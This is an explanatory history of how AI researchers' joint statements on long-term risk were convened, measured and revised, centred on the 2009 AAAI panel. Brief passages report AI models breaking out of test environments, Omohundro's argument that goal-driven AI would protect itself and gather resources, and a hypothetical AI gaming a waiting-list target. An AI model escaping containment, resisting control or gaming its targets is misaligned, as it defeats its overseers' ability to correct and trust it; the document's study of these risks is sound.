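# How AI Researchers' Collective Statements on Long-Term Risk Were Made and Revised, 2008–2026

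## Who issues statements on AI risk, and how expert agreement is measured

Since 2008, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have issued several joint statements about the long-term risks of their field. The best known are the report of a panel that met in 2009, the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and a one-sentence warning in May 2023 about human extinction. Each is a consensus statement, meaning a text that its publisher presents as the shared view of a group of experts. The experts may not fully share that view, and the level of agreement found depends a good deal on how the publisher measured it.

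Only two of the main statements came from a professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which set up a panel in 2008–2009 and another that reported in March 2025. Non-profit organisations with a declared concern about AI risk produced the 2015, 2017 and 2023 statements, although many AAAI members signed them. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, signed the one-sentence 2023 statement and also sat on the 2025 panel.

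### What the statements are about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better AI systems, which then design better ones still, so that capability rises very fast. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and AAAI cited him when it set out the questions for its first panel. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction in a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies. The process is also called recursive self-improvement (RSI), the term three governance organisations used when they urged countries to limit it in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

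Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions have major consequences. This can happen without the systems rebelling. For example, a power company has partly lost control if its engineers no longer understand the software that runs its grid and cannot switch it off without causing a blackout.

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. If a hospital asks a system to shorten its waiting list and the system deletes patients from it, the system has met the target in a way nobody wanted.

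Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans.

People often conflate loss of control, human extinction and an intelligence explosion. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) reported on the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI and that it could "ultimately threaten humanity's survival". It takes a lot of argument to get from the first claim to the second, and a researcher can expect people to lose control of some important systems but still think extinction very unlikely. It is also possible to fear extinction without believing in an intelligence explosion, for instance because a terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton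 and Yoshua Bengio, has argued that recent incidents in which AI models broke out of test environments are mainly engineering failures and no sign of an existential risk. It therefore matters a great deal which of these ideas a statement includes.

### The conveners

The convener of a statement is the person or body that chooses the participants, sets the question and publishes the result. One convener, AAAI, is a non-profit scientific society founded in 1979 that runs conferences, publishes a quarterly magazine for its members and awards grants and scholarships. People join it because they work on AI, whatever they think about the risks, so its panels have a claim to speak from inside the profession that the other conveners lack. That claim is limited because AAAI's president, rather than a vote of the members, started each study.

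The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, began in May 2014 with a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to its *Our history*. It organised a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and an accompanying open letter, the 2017 conference that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, and the March 2023 letter asking for a pause in the largest AI training runs. FLI's *Our mission* openly states the institute's starting point, that humanity can now "affect, and even destroy, all life on earth".

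The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), also a non-profit, published the 2023 sentence on extinction. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the organization's purpose as reducing societal-scale risk from AI through research, field-building and advocacy. CAIS's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the text is short because experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement would make that easier. Helping experts speak up is a good reason to keep the text short, but it is a different aim from measuring how many of them agree.

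The newest of the four bodies is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with it, traces it to a steering committee that Russell chaired from May 2024; the association became a legal entity that November. It held its first conference on 6–7 February 2025 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. According to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025), the meeting closed with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry. A second conference followed in Paris in February 2026. Like AAAI, IASEAI is a membership organisation, with more than 2,000 members. It is closer to FLI in that its founders wanted a civil-society voice for a particular cause, and people who join have presumably already taken a side.

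These bodies also have overlapping members and financial ties. Russell signed the CAIS statement, sat on the AAAI panel and is a founder of IASEAI. Francesca Rossi, who commissioned the 2025 report as AAAI president, later served on IASEAI's council. Treating the statements as independent measures of expert opinion therefore counts some people several times. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), published in July, recommends a $1.95 million grant to IASEAI for general support.

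In 2026 signatories also wrote statements themselves. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries published a letter on AI systems capable of cyberattacks. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed it, said the group wrote it after consulting AI and security specialists, out of concern that models were breaking out of their test environments (Riehl, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

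| Date | Statement | Convener | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Panel on Long-Term AI Futures | AAAI | Commissioned panel |
| January 2015 | Letter from the Puerto Rico conference | FLI | Open letter |
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | FLI | Vote on wording, then signatures |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | FLI | Open letter |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | CAIS | Signature drive |
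| February 2025 | Ten-point call to action | IASEAI | Statement at the close of a conference |
| March 2025 | Panel on the Future of AI Research | AAAI | Commissioned panel and survey |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of frontier AI companies | Signature drive |
| October 2026 | Letter on containing AI systems | AI and security researchers | Open letter |

### Four ways to find out what experts agree on

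A hypothetical profession of 100 experts helps show how the methods differ. Forty of them believe that AI could cause human extinction and 60 do not, but nobody knows these numbers. Four conveners try to find them out.

One convener sets up a commissioned panel, a small group that deliberates and reports, and picks ten people for it. Conveners pick people they know and respect, so the panel could easily contain two believers or eight, whereas a random draw would produce four on average and a majority of believers about 15% of the time. This kind of distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises when the people who are invited, answer or sign differ from the profession as a whole. The ten then talk for some months and publish a single text, perhaps concluding that most of them doubt the danger but think it deserves study, without reporting that 40% of the profession believes in it.

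Unlike a tally, a panel can explain the reasons for its members' views, and the members have time to hear objections and change their minds. For the 2025 report, Rossi chose 24 researchers, who held monthly calls between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and met for a full day in January. A note in AAAI (2025) correctly describes the findings as the opinions of the panel members. The pool of people who serve on such panels is not very large. Seven of the 25 people on the 2008–2009 list also sat on the 2025 panel, including Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who co-chaired the earlier one.

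Another convener holds a conference and asks for a vote on wording. The topic attracts people who worry about it, so the 50 experts who come include 30 of the 40 who believe AI could cause human extinction and only 20 of the 60 others. The sentence "AI could cause human extinction" gets 30 votes. Whether the group adopts it depends on the agreement threshold, the share of participants who must support a sentence. It passes under a simple majority, which makes a minority view in the profession the view of the conference, but fails under a 90% threshold. The convener might then try "researchers should study whether AI could cause human extinction", get 46 votes, and publish it as a principle with 92% support. A careless reader will take that 92% for the share of experts who fear extinction.

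A high threshold for agreement keeps a faction from presenting its opinion as everyone's, but it also leads drafters to soften or drop contested sentences. Unless the convener publishes the failed votes, readers can't see that disagreement. Who attended matters just as much. The Future of Life Institute describes its expert conferences as invite-only in *Asilomar AI Principles*, and the 2017 principles came out of one of them.

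Another method is the signature drive, in which the convener circulates a fixed text, usually an open letter, for people to sign or ignore. Twenty-five of the 40 believers sign. The other 15 missed the email, disliked a phrase or worried about their employers. A reader who sees 25 names can conclude that at least 25 experts hold the view, if the signatories meant what they signed. But the list doesn't record who declined, so the true number could be anywhere from 25 to 100.

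CAIS confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact, which guards against forged names but does not count the people who did not sign. CAIS did disclose that Meta's leaders had not signed, and Reuters noted LeCun's absence from the October 2026 letter. LeCun has explained his reasons in public, but for most people who do not sign, nobody can tell whether they disagreed or did not get to the email.

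People who sign the same statement do not necessarily agree with one another. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories by late July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. In comments added to their signatures, John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate, while Gao wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. These are rather different beliefs, but each counts as one signature. Signature drives are better at showing who is willing to take a position publicly than how closely the signatories agree. After the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, it became hard to maintain that only outsiders worried about the pace of AI research.

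The last convener runs a survey and sends all 100 experts the same question. If every expert were equally likely to reply, the result would be near 40%. If believers are twice as likely to reply as the others, so that 16 of the 40 believers and 12 of the 60 others answer, the result is 16 out of 28, or 57%. If believers are half as likely to reply, it is 25%. The experts' views are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because different people replied. In general, if the true share of believers is *p* and they are *k* times as likely to reply as the others, the survey result will be *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

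The survey still has an advantage over the list of names because it counts the people who say no. If 16 of 100 people say yes, 12 say no and 72 don't answer, between 16 and 88 of them agree. Readers can work out this range if the convener publishes the response rate. But people answer surveys in minutes, without hearing the other side, and a small change in the question can change the result.

AAAI added a survey to its 2025 panel, hoping to include the opinion of its entire community, and received 475 responses. Two thirds of respondents were mainly affiliated with academia, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose AI reasoning, and 79% of those said reasoning was relevant to their own research. They probably chose the topic because they work on it. The answers are therefore useful evidence of what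 people interested in reasoning think, but much weaker evidence of what AAAI's members as a whole think.

### The 1975 Asilomar meeting

The name Asilomar recurs in this history because of a meeting about biology. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or inserting DNA from tumour-causing viruses. The request had no legal force, but researchers largely followed it.

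In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the moratorium. They concluded that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and restricted laboratories, and the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They postponed a few kinds of experiment, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The organisers put their statement to a vote on the last day, and only a handful of participants opposed it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines, which bound the researchers it funded.

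The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA was an appealing precedent for AI researchers. Scientists had raised the alarm about their own work before anyone was hurt, paused it, agreed on rules and then resumed. AAAI's first panel met at the same conference centre in February 2009, and FLI held a conference there in 2017.

The two meetings were less alike than their shared venue suggests. The biologists could name the experiments that worried them, relatively few laboratories could do those experiments, and a large public funder could make the conclusions conditions of its grants. The organisers had also narrowed the question by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes largely off the agenda. AAAI's panel had no moratorium to lift, and it faced a much broader question about machines that did not yet exist.

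## The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the first of these statements in 2008, while he was president of AAAI. He and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, chaired the panel and wrote its report. Horvitz could therefore influence the panel's conclusions by setting the question, leading the discussion and describing the outcome.

### The members and their instructions

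Horvitz meant the study mainly for the field itself. Grosz and Stone, who had both been on the panel, called it a "largely field-internal reflection" in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). But Horvitz gave the panel broad instructions. According to the terms of reference on AAAI's website, it was to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the prospect that computers would match or surpass human intelligence. Horvitz wanted the panel to respond to the fear that people would lose control of such machines, examine the legal, ethical and economic consequences, and suggest what researchers could do in advance. The panel would also consider whether the field needed research guidelines, or policies to constrain how autonomous systems behave.

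The panel's terms of reference leaned a little towards reassurance. Its report was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", which partly framed the problem as one of public perception. The terms mentioned I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion alongside Hollywood films and Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. They also cited Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had predicted a "singularity", a point at which machines surpass people and change becomes too fast to foresee. Still, the terms left the panel free to conclude that the danger was real.

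AAAI listed 25 members, who worked in three groups. David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired the group on the pace of AI progress, concerns about it and control. Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired one on potentially disruptive advances, and David Waltz of Columbia University chaired one on ethical and legal challenges. The other members, besides the two co-chairs, were Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, David Parkes, Edwina Rissland, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. The members were distinguished. Thrun, for example, had led the Stanford team whose driverless car won a US government desert race in 2005.

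The members talked by email and telephone for several months and then met at Asilomar in February 2009. The caption to AAAI's group photograph dates the meeting to Saturday and Sunday, 21–22 February, which suggests it lasted two days, or three counting a Friday arrival. The caption names 19 people but omits panel members Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone, so about a quarter of the panel seems to have missed its only meeting in person. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) described the whole exercise as a one-year study, though most of that year consisted of exchanges by email and telephone.

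The panel first presented its work in public on 15 July 2009, in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena, California. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists Horvitz and Selman as moderators and Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz as speakers.

### The interim report of August 2009

A month later the co-chairs issued a short interim report through AAAI under their two names, so it is strictly their account of the panel's views. They wrote that the members were deeply optimistic about AI and expected it to bring great benefits in healthcare, transport, education, commerce and scientific research. They then discussed the three groups in turn.

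McAllester's group had looked at popular hopes and fears about the long run. The chairs complained that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the many ordinary opportunities and problems of using AI. They placed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity and welcomed it, at one extreme, and people who feared "the rise of intelligent machines" at the other. They attributed this fear to popular novels and films, and did not mention here that someone might have reached it by argument.

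The chairs next reported the finding that people later quoted most, that there was "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". They extended this skepticism to the singularity and to "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The qualifier "large-scale" means that the statement doesn't rule out smaller failures, in which people lose control of a particular system for a while. Other parts of the report treat those as a normal engineering problem.

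The group also suggested public outreach to explain "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists felt comfortable, along with education about how AI could improve people's lives. It wanted attention to return to shorter-term challenges that people could act on.

The same group nevertheless asked for research that bears directly on control. Its members agreed on the value of better methods for understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do. Verification means checking in advance that a system stays within set limits, for instance by proving that a program running a railway junction can never send two trains onto the same stretch of track at once. Some panellists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish different kinds, to help people judge how likely each was and what risks it carried.

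These recommendations are hard to reconcile. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could judge its likelihood, it was early to tell the public that it was unlikely. The phrase could cover both AI systems that improve themselves by a few per cent a year and systems that go from mediocre to superhuman in a weekend. Someone could think the first almost certain and the second almost impossible. The report does not make clear which of these the panel doubted.

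Tambe's group dealt with nearer-term problems, and its part of the report is more specific. Its members wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, so that a service could adapt to its users without exposing their personal information. They also wanted machines that work well alongside people and hand control back to them smoothly, which would require the machines to be able to explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty. For example, a navigation system that cannot determine whether the road ahead is open should be able to warn the driver in time to act.

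The group also discussed deliberate misuse by criminals, organisations and hostile governments. The chairs knew of no such case, but could easily imagine viruses and worms that used machine learning to study a person or company over a long period, through many channels, and then secretly did costly damage. They recommended starting defensive research in computer security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any such attack. The panel was therefore willing to recommend precautions against a danger it had not yet seen, at least when it could picture how the harm would happen.

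Waltz's group considered systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or a military target. Its members asked whether existing law could settle who is liable when such a system causes harm that nobody foresaw. They also discussed machines that imitate emotion. A robot that appears to care for an elderly patient, but has no feelings, could affect the patient in ways that computer scientists aren't trained to predict. The group recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

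### What the scepticism rested on

The interim report contains no references. The chairs wrote that participants had reviewed "prior writings and thinking" about an intelligence explosion, but did not say which writings, what arguments these contained or where those arguments failed. They also gave no probabilities, so "low likelihood" could mean one chance in ten thousand or one in five, and a government would respond very differently to the two.

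The report also gives no estimate of when anything might happen, although Horvitz had asked about timing. AAAI's website gives the full name of Tambe's group as "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but by August the group's section of the report had the heading "Shorter-Term Challenges".

People who took the risk more seriously complained about the lack of argument, including one in an online discussion who said the panel had published nothing to justify its position. This is a fair criticism of the report, since the chairs recommended explaining why scientists were comfortable and then did not explain it. The study's other product was Horvitz and Selman's *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features*, a set of slides with the study's highlights that accompanied the one-hour briefing in Pasadena.

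In the interim report, the panel's chairs wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and also for its association with the biologists' meeting of 1975. They hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists'. But they were firm that the likeness ended there, because the biologists had urgently needed to deal with a fast-moving new technique, whereas AI was making "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists openly called "somewhat disappointing". Some panellists thought the sense of urgency about AI came from non-experts, and the chairs gave the example of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name.

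Much of what people knew in 2009 supported this judgement. After more than fifty years of AI research, computers still could not reliably name the objects in an ordinary photograph. Some of the field's founders had made confident forecasts that failed badly. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. Panellists who remembered the funding cuts and ridicule that followed such promises had good reason to distrust anyone who announced the arrival of thinking machines. The case for an intelligence explosion was also almost entirely theoretical. No program had made itself even slightly better at AI research and then used the improvement to make itself better again, so nobody could measure how fast the process might go or tell whether it would stall.

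The panel's research advice also limited the harm if the panel turned out to be wrong. Work on verifying what complex systems will do is useful even if an intelligence explosion never comes, and far more useful if one does. This reading fits Selman's later recollection, in *Intelligence Explosion*, of a general feeling that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action.

But slow progress in the past is mainly evidence against human-level AI arriving in the next ten years. It is much weaker evidence about whether it will arrive within fifty years, or whether people could control it. A panel on "long-term AI futures" had to answer those questions too, and the chairs' remarks about graceful progress do not address them. The panel's scepticism was therefore well founded for the near future. It may have been right or wrong about the long term, but readers cannot check this from the report.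 The advice to reassure the public was the weakest part, because outsiders would have had to trust the conclusion on the panel's reputation alone.

### Disagreement inside the panel

The interim report contains no vote or minority statement, but its wording has two small signs of disagreement. The scepticism was "overall", a word a chair might use whether 24 members agreed or 15 did. "Some panelists" wanted further work on the intelligence explosion, which suggests that others did not see the need.

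One member's views became public on 31 July 2009, when the computer scientist Lance Fortnow published *The Singularity* on the blog Computational Complexity. The post described a conversation with McAllester, the chair of the group that had examined the intelligence explosion. McAllester expected two milestones. First, people would find that they could easily converse with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. The second milestone was what he called the AI chain reaction, in which a computer makes a better version of itself, which then does the same. He would not commit to a date, but he said that computers could out-think people within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually.

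McAllester's chain reaction is what others call an intelligence explosion. The chair of the group that discussed the subject therefore apparently thought it certain in the long run, while the panel overall was sceptical. The evidence is only a friend's summary of a chat, and Fortnow did not record whether McAllester thought the outcome dangerous. McAllester may simply have been in a minority, but a reader of the interim report could not tell that such a minority existed or that it included the chair of the relevant group. He also did not speak at the July briefing, where the chairs of both other groups did. There may be an innocent reason for that, but the audience in Pasadena probably heard less about his view as a result.

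Fortnow disagreed with McAllester because he believed that people think in ways computers never can. One reader of the blog compared this to the belief of 19th-century chemists that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory. Computer scientists in 2009 held a wide range of opinions on the matter, so "overall skepticism" is a poor summary.

Later summaries by panel members support this. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, slides for a 2015 conference session, Grosz listed among the panel's findings that the AI community had differences of opinion about disruption and loss of control. Horvitz (2016), in slides with the same title for a separate talk, listed "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" as a finding and did not mention scepticism. Both also warned of technical surprises that could make AI suddenly more capable, and Horvitz added the "relevance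 of containment", meaning ways to keep an AI system inside a closed environment. The interim report includes neither this warning nor the point about containment.

The panel may have discussed all this in 2009, and the chairs may have left it out of a short text. Or Grosz and Horvitz may have remembered the discussion differently after AI had begun to advance quickly. Hindsight probably influenced their account somewhat, because Grosz's example of a technical surprise was deep learning, which became the dominant approach in AI only after the panel had finished. But the slides' description of the differences of opinion matches what McAllester told Fortnow at the time. Most likely, members did disagree about superintelligence in 2009, and the word "overall" obscured the disagreement.

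### Who was not in the room

None of the people who had made the case for the risk sat on the panel. AAAI cited Good and Vinge in the terms of reference but did not list either as a member. By 2009 there was also a little more recent work. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had been writing about superintelligence and human extinction for several years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in California, had published a long chapter on AI as a global risk in 2008. That same year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, since both would help it reach the goal. The panel's members may well have read some of this work, but none of these writers was there to answer objections. Because the panel meant to tell the public not to worry, it would have benefited from testing its view against theirs.

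There is a case for leaving these writers out. Horvitz wanted AI scientists to reflect on their own field, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not build AI systems for a living. If half the members had been people known for their alarm, the panel could not have claimed to represent mainstream researchers. Horvitz could have avoided this problem by inviting a few of them to speak without making them members, but nothing in the report suggests he did.

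Other specialists were missing too. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on building machines that can make moral decisions, looked through the list of members in July and remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had taken part. They belonged to that community, so they were hardly neutral. However, the chairs more or less conceded the point a few weeks later. The panel was made up almost entirely of computer scientists, and in its report on ethical and legal questions the chairs recommended engaging ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

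A different gathering in 2009 shows how much the choice of participants mattered. The AGI-09 conference was for researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* includes a workshop whose organisers asked whether robots smarter than people could seize power and dominate human society, and whether people could make such machines morally better than themselves. A survey of experts at the conference found that most expected AGI fairly soon. h+ Magazine (2010) reported that even the most pessimistic participants gave at least a 10% chance that researchers would reach some AGI milestones within a few decades. It also reported that all but four participants said they were actively doing AI research.

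These experts were no more typical of the profession than Horvitz's panel was. Few people would travel to a conference on AGI if they thought it impossible, so this group was biased in the opposite direction from the panel. Still, two groups of working AI researchers looked at much the same evidence in the same year and formed quite different expectations. The AAAI panel had the more eminent members and the authority of a professional society, and its conclusion became the one people cited as the view of the field.

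Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, thought the panel had the wrong sort of expert. He argued that skill in building AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, much as a specialist in cement need not know where to put the emergency exits. He added that AI researchers have a motive to play down the danger because their careers and funding depend on the unobstructed development of AI. Both points count somewhat against a panel of AI researchers who recommended reassuring the public about AI. They are not decisive, since career interests can also bias people who write books about the danger of AI, and in 2009 the field of AI safety barely existed, so few people could have been experts in it.

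Yampolskiy went further and cited the panel as an example of "AI Risk Deniers", people who reject any concern about AI, including systems already in use. This is wrong, because the panel worried about malware, privacy, liability and automated weapons, and asked for research on all the concerns its groups had raised. He quoted the paragraph about scepticism at length but stopped just before the sentence beginning "Nevertheless", in which the chairs called for more research on understanding and verifying complex systems.

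### The New York Times story

Most people who heard of the panel in 2009 learned of it from a front-page *New York Times* story on Sunday 26 July, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The story ran eleven days after the briefing in Pasadena and before the interim report came out, so readers could not compare the article with the panel's own text.

The headline was nearly the opposite of the panel's main finding. The chairs later wrote that scientists were comfortable, and that mostly non-scientists worried about machines outsmarting people. Fortnow, who knew several of the panellists, wrote in Computational Complexity that the article read a bit like bad science fiction. McAllester, however, did expect machines to outsmart people, whether or not this worried him.

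Other outlets then picked up the story and made it more alarming. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* reported that the scientists had debated limits on AI research and hoped for guidelines like those of the 1970s, and that many of them worried that robots able to kill on their own already existed. The interim report contains no proposal to limit research, and mentions weapons only as an example of a decision that a machine might one day make or advise on. But Horvitz's terms of reference did raise the possibility of research guidelines and of policies to constrain autonomous systems, and the members could easily have discussed both at Asilomar without the chairs recording it.

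According to Gizmodo, Mitchell, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, went into the meeting optimistic about AI and thinking that Kurzweil was far off in his predictions, and so was Bill Joy, a software pioneer who had warned about the dangers of new technology. The meeting made him want to speak out more, and the issue he singled out was the vast amount of data that companies and governments collect about people's lives. Under that headline, readers could easily misread his quoted remarks as showing that he had come to fear superintelligence.

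There was also scorn from the other side. Gizmodo quoted Chris Dixon, a technology investor, who said that the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress, not worried about too much". His remark is closer to the interim report than the headline was, since the chairs also wrote that AI scientists found their progress disappointing. The advice to explain the low likelihood of radical outcomes appeared within weeks of this coverage. The chairs did not mention the *Times* article, but they almost certainly knew about it, and AAAI still links to it from the panel's page.

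### The final report

The chairs called their August text an interim report because, as they wrote in AAAI, the panel had not yet issued its final one. The panel almost certainly never issued a final report. A book reprinted the interim report in 2012 and left the sentence about the final report unchanged. AAAI's page on the panel has the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena, but nothing later. Grosz and Stone, who would have known of a final report if there had been one, sent readers to that same page for the panel's findings in 2018.

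The interim report lacked arguments, references and differences of opinion, and without a fuller report, the reasoning behind the panel's best-known sentence remains largely unrecorded. According to Grosz and Stone, the panel's findings and the reactions to them led Horvitz to design a successor, a study of AI's effects on society that he intended to run for at least a hundred years.

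## How the panel's view was revised between 2014 and 2016

By the start of 2015, Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, thought many AI researchers no longer shared its view. In his slides for an FLI conference in Puerto Rico, he recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and had struck people as too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently, and progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

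The main reason he gave was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that another part of the system would supply a description of its surroundings, which was usually impossible. Selman said that even Stanley, the driverless car with which Thrun's team won the 2005 desert race, drove "blind". A planning program can work out how to clear a table only if it has the positions of the plates. Once software could find the plates in a camera image, decades of older work on planning became useful in a real kitchen.

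Selman also credited deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on a great deal of data. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. He admitted that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had already moved away from neural networks. This counts against the panel chairs' reasoning in 2009, when they treated AI's slow pace as a reason for calm. At that time, the ideas behind the next big advance were already more than twenty years old, and most experts expected little from them.

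Selman's account is one participant's testimony. He knew the panel's discussions as well as anyone, but he did not say how large "a good fraction" was, and he met these researchers when the subject was fashionable. He had not become very worried himself. In an interview that month for Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians. His slides are therefore better evidence that researchers had changed their minds about the speed of progress than about the danger.

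Selman also saw no consensus on what to do. He contrasted AI with the biology of 1975, where researchers could contain the dangerous experiments. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which already existed and had many other uses. He preferred built-in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the system as it runs.

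### Stanford's hundred-year study

Eric Horvitz, the other co-chair, took a slower approach. In his 2014 memo, he explained that one meeting could not easily deal with many of the questions the panel had raised, so he wanted a programme that would keep returning to them. He proposed it to Stanford University early in 2014, and Stanford accepted in June. Under his design, a Standing Committee with rotating members recruits a new Study Panel every five years, which works for about a year and publishes a report. The panel is again commissioned, but the committee that picks its members and frames its question is separate from the panel itself.

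One of the 18 possible topics Horvitz listed was the loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether superintelligent systems could really threaten humanity, by what paths, and what research would make this less likely. These questions left the matter more open than the panel had when it advised explaining "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". He still expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work to outweigh such concerns, and he wrote that people's anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted". He also wanted to examine whether premature fear might slow or shut down valuable research.

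The first Study Panel did not take up most of this. Four of the seven Standing Committee members had served on the 2009 panel: Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell and the committee's chair, Barbara Grosz. They recruited Peter Stone, another 2009 member, to lead a panel of 17, which also included Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe from the earlier group. The committee asked the panel to consider how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel chose eight areas, including transport, healthcare, education and employment, and left out military uses because of the focus on cities.

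In the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reasoned that nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, and that nobody was likely to do so in the near future. Someone who feared a superintelligence in 2060 could agree with all of this. The panel went further in a remark about films, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". It gave no argument for this claim, which was about the long term and so lay outside the question the committee had set.

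The panel also expected AI techniques to improve gradually, but said that a small gain in methods, data or computing power could occasionally produce a transformative application. It recommended that governments hire more people who understand AI and remove legal obstacles for outsiders who want to examine companies' systems, and that public and private funders pay for more research on AI's social effects. It warned that public fear might drive AI development underground and so hinder work on safety. On superintelligence, the 2016 report resembles the 2009 interim report in tone but contains even less on the subject. The panel thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", but did not record what they had disagreed about.

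### The Puerto Rico meeting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took up the long-term questions directly at its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz and Selman among eleven scientific organisers. The others included Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi and the three founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought a year earlier. The money came from FLI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had also co-founded both organisations.

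The writers whom AAAI had left out in 2009 attended this meeting. Nick Bostrom spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", along with Selman, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge joined the discussion that followed. Other sessions covered jobs, the law and the route to human-level AI. Wendell Wallach, who had complained that the 2009 panel had no specialists in machine ethics, also came. At least five members of that panel attended, so the two sides could answer each other directly.

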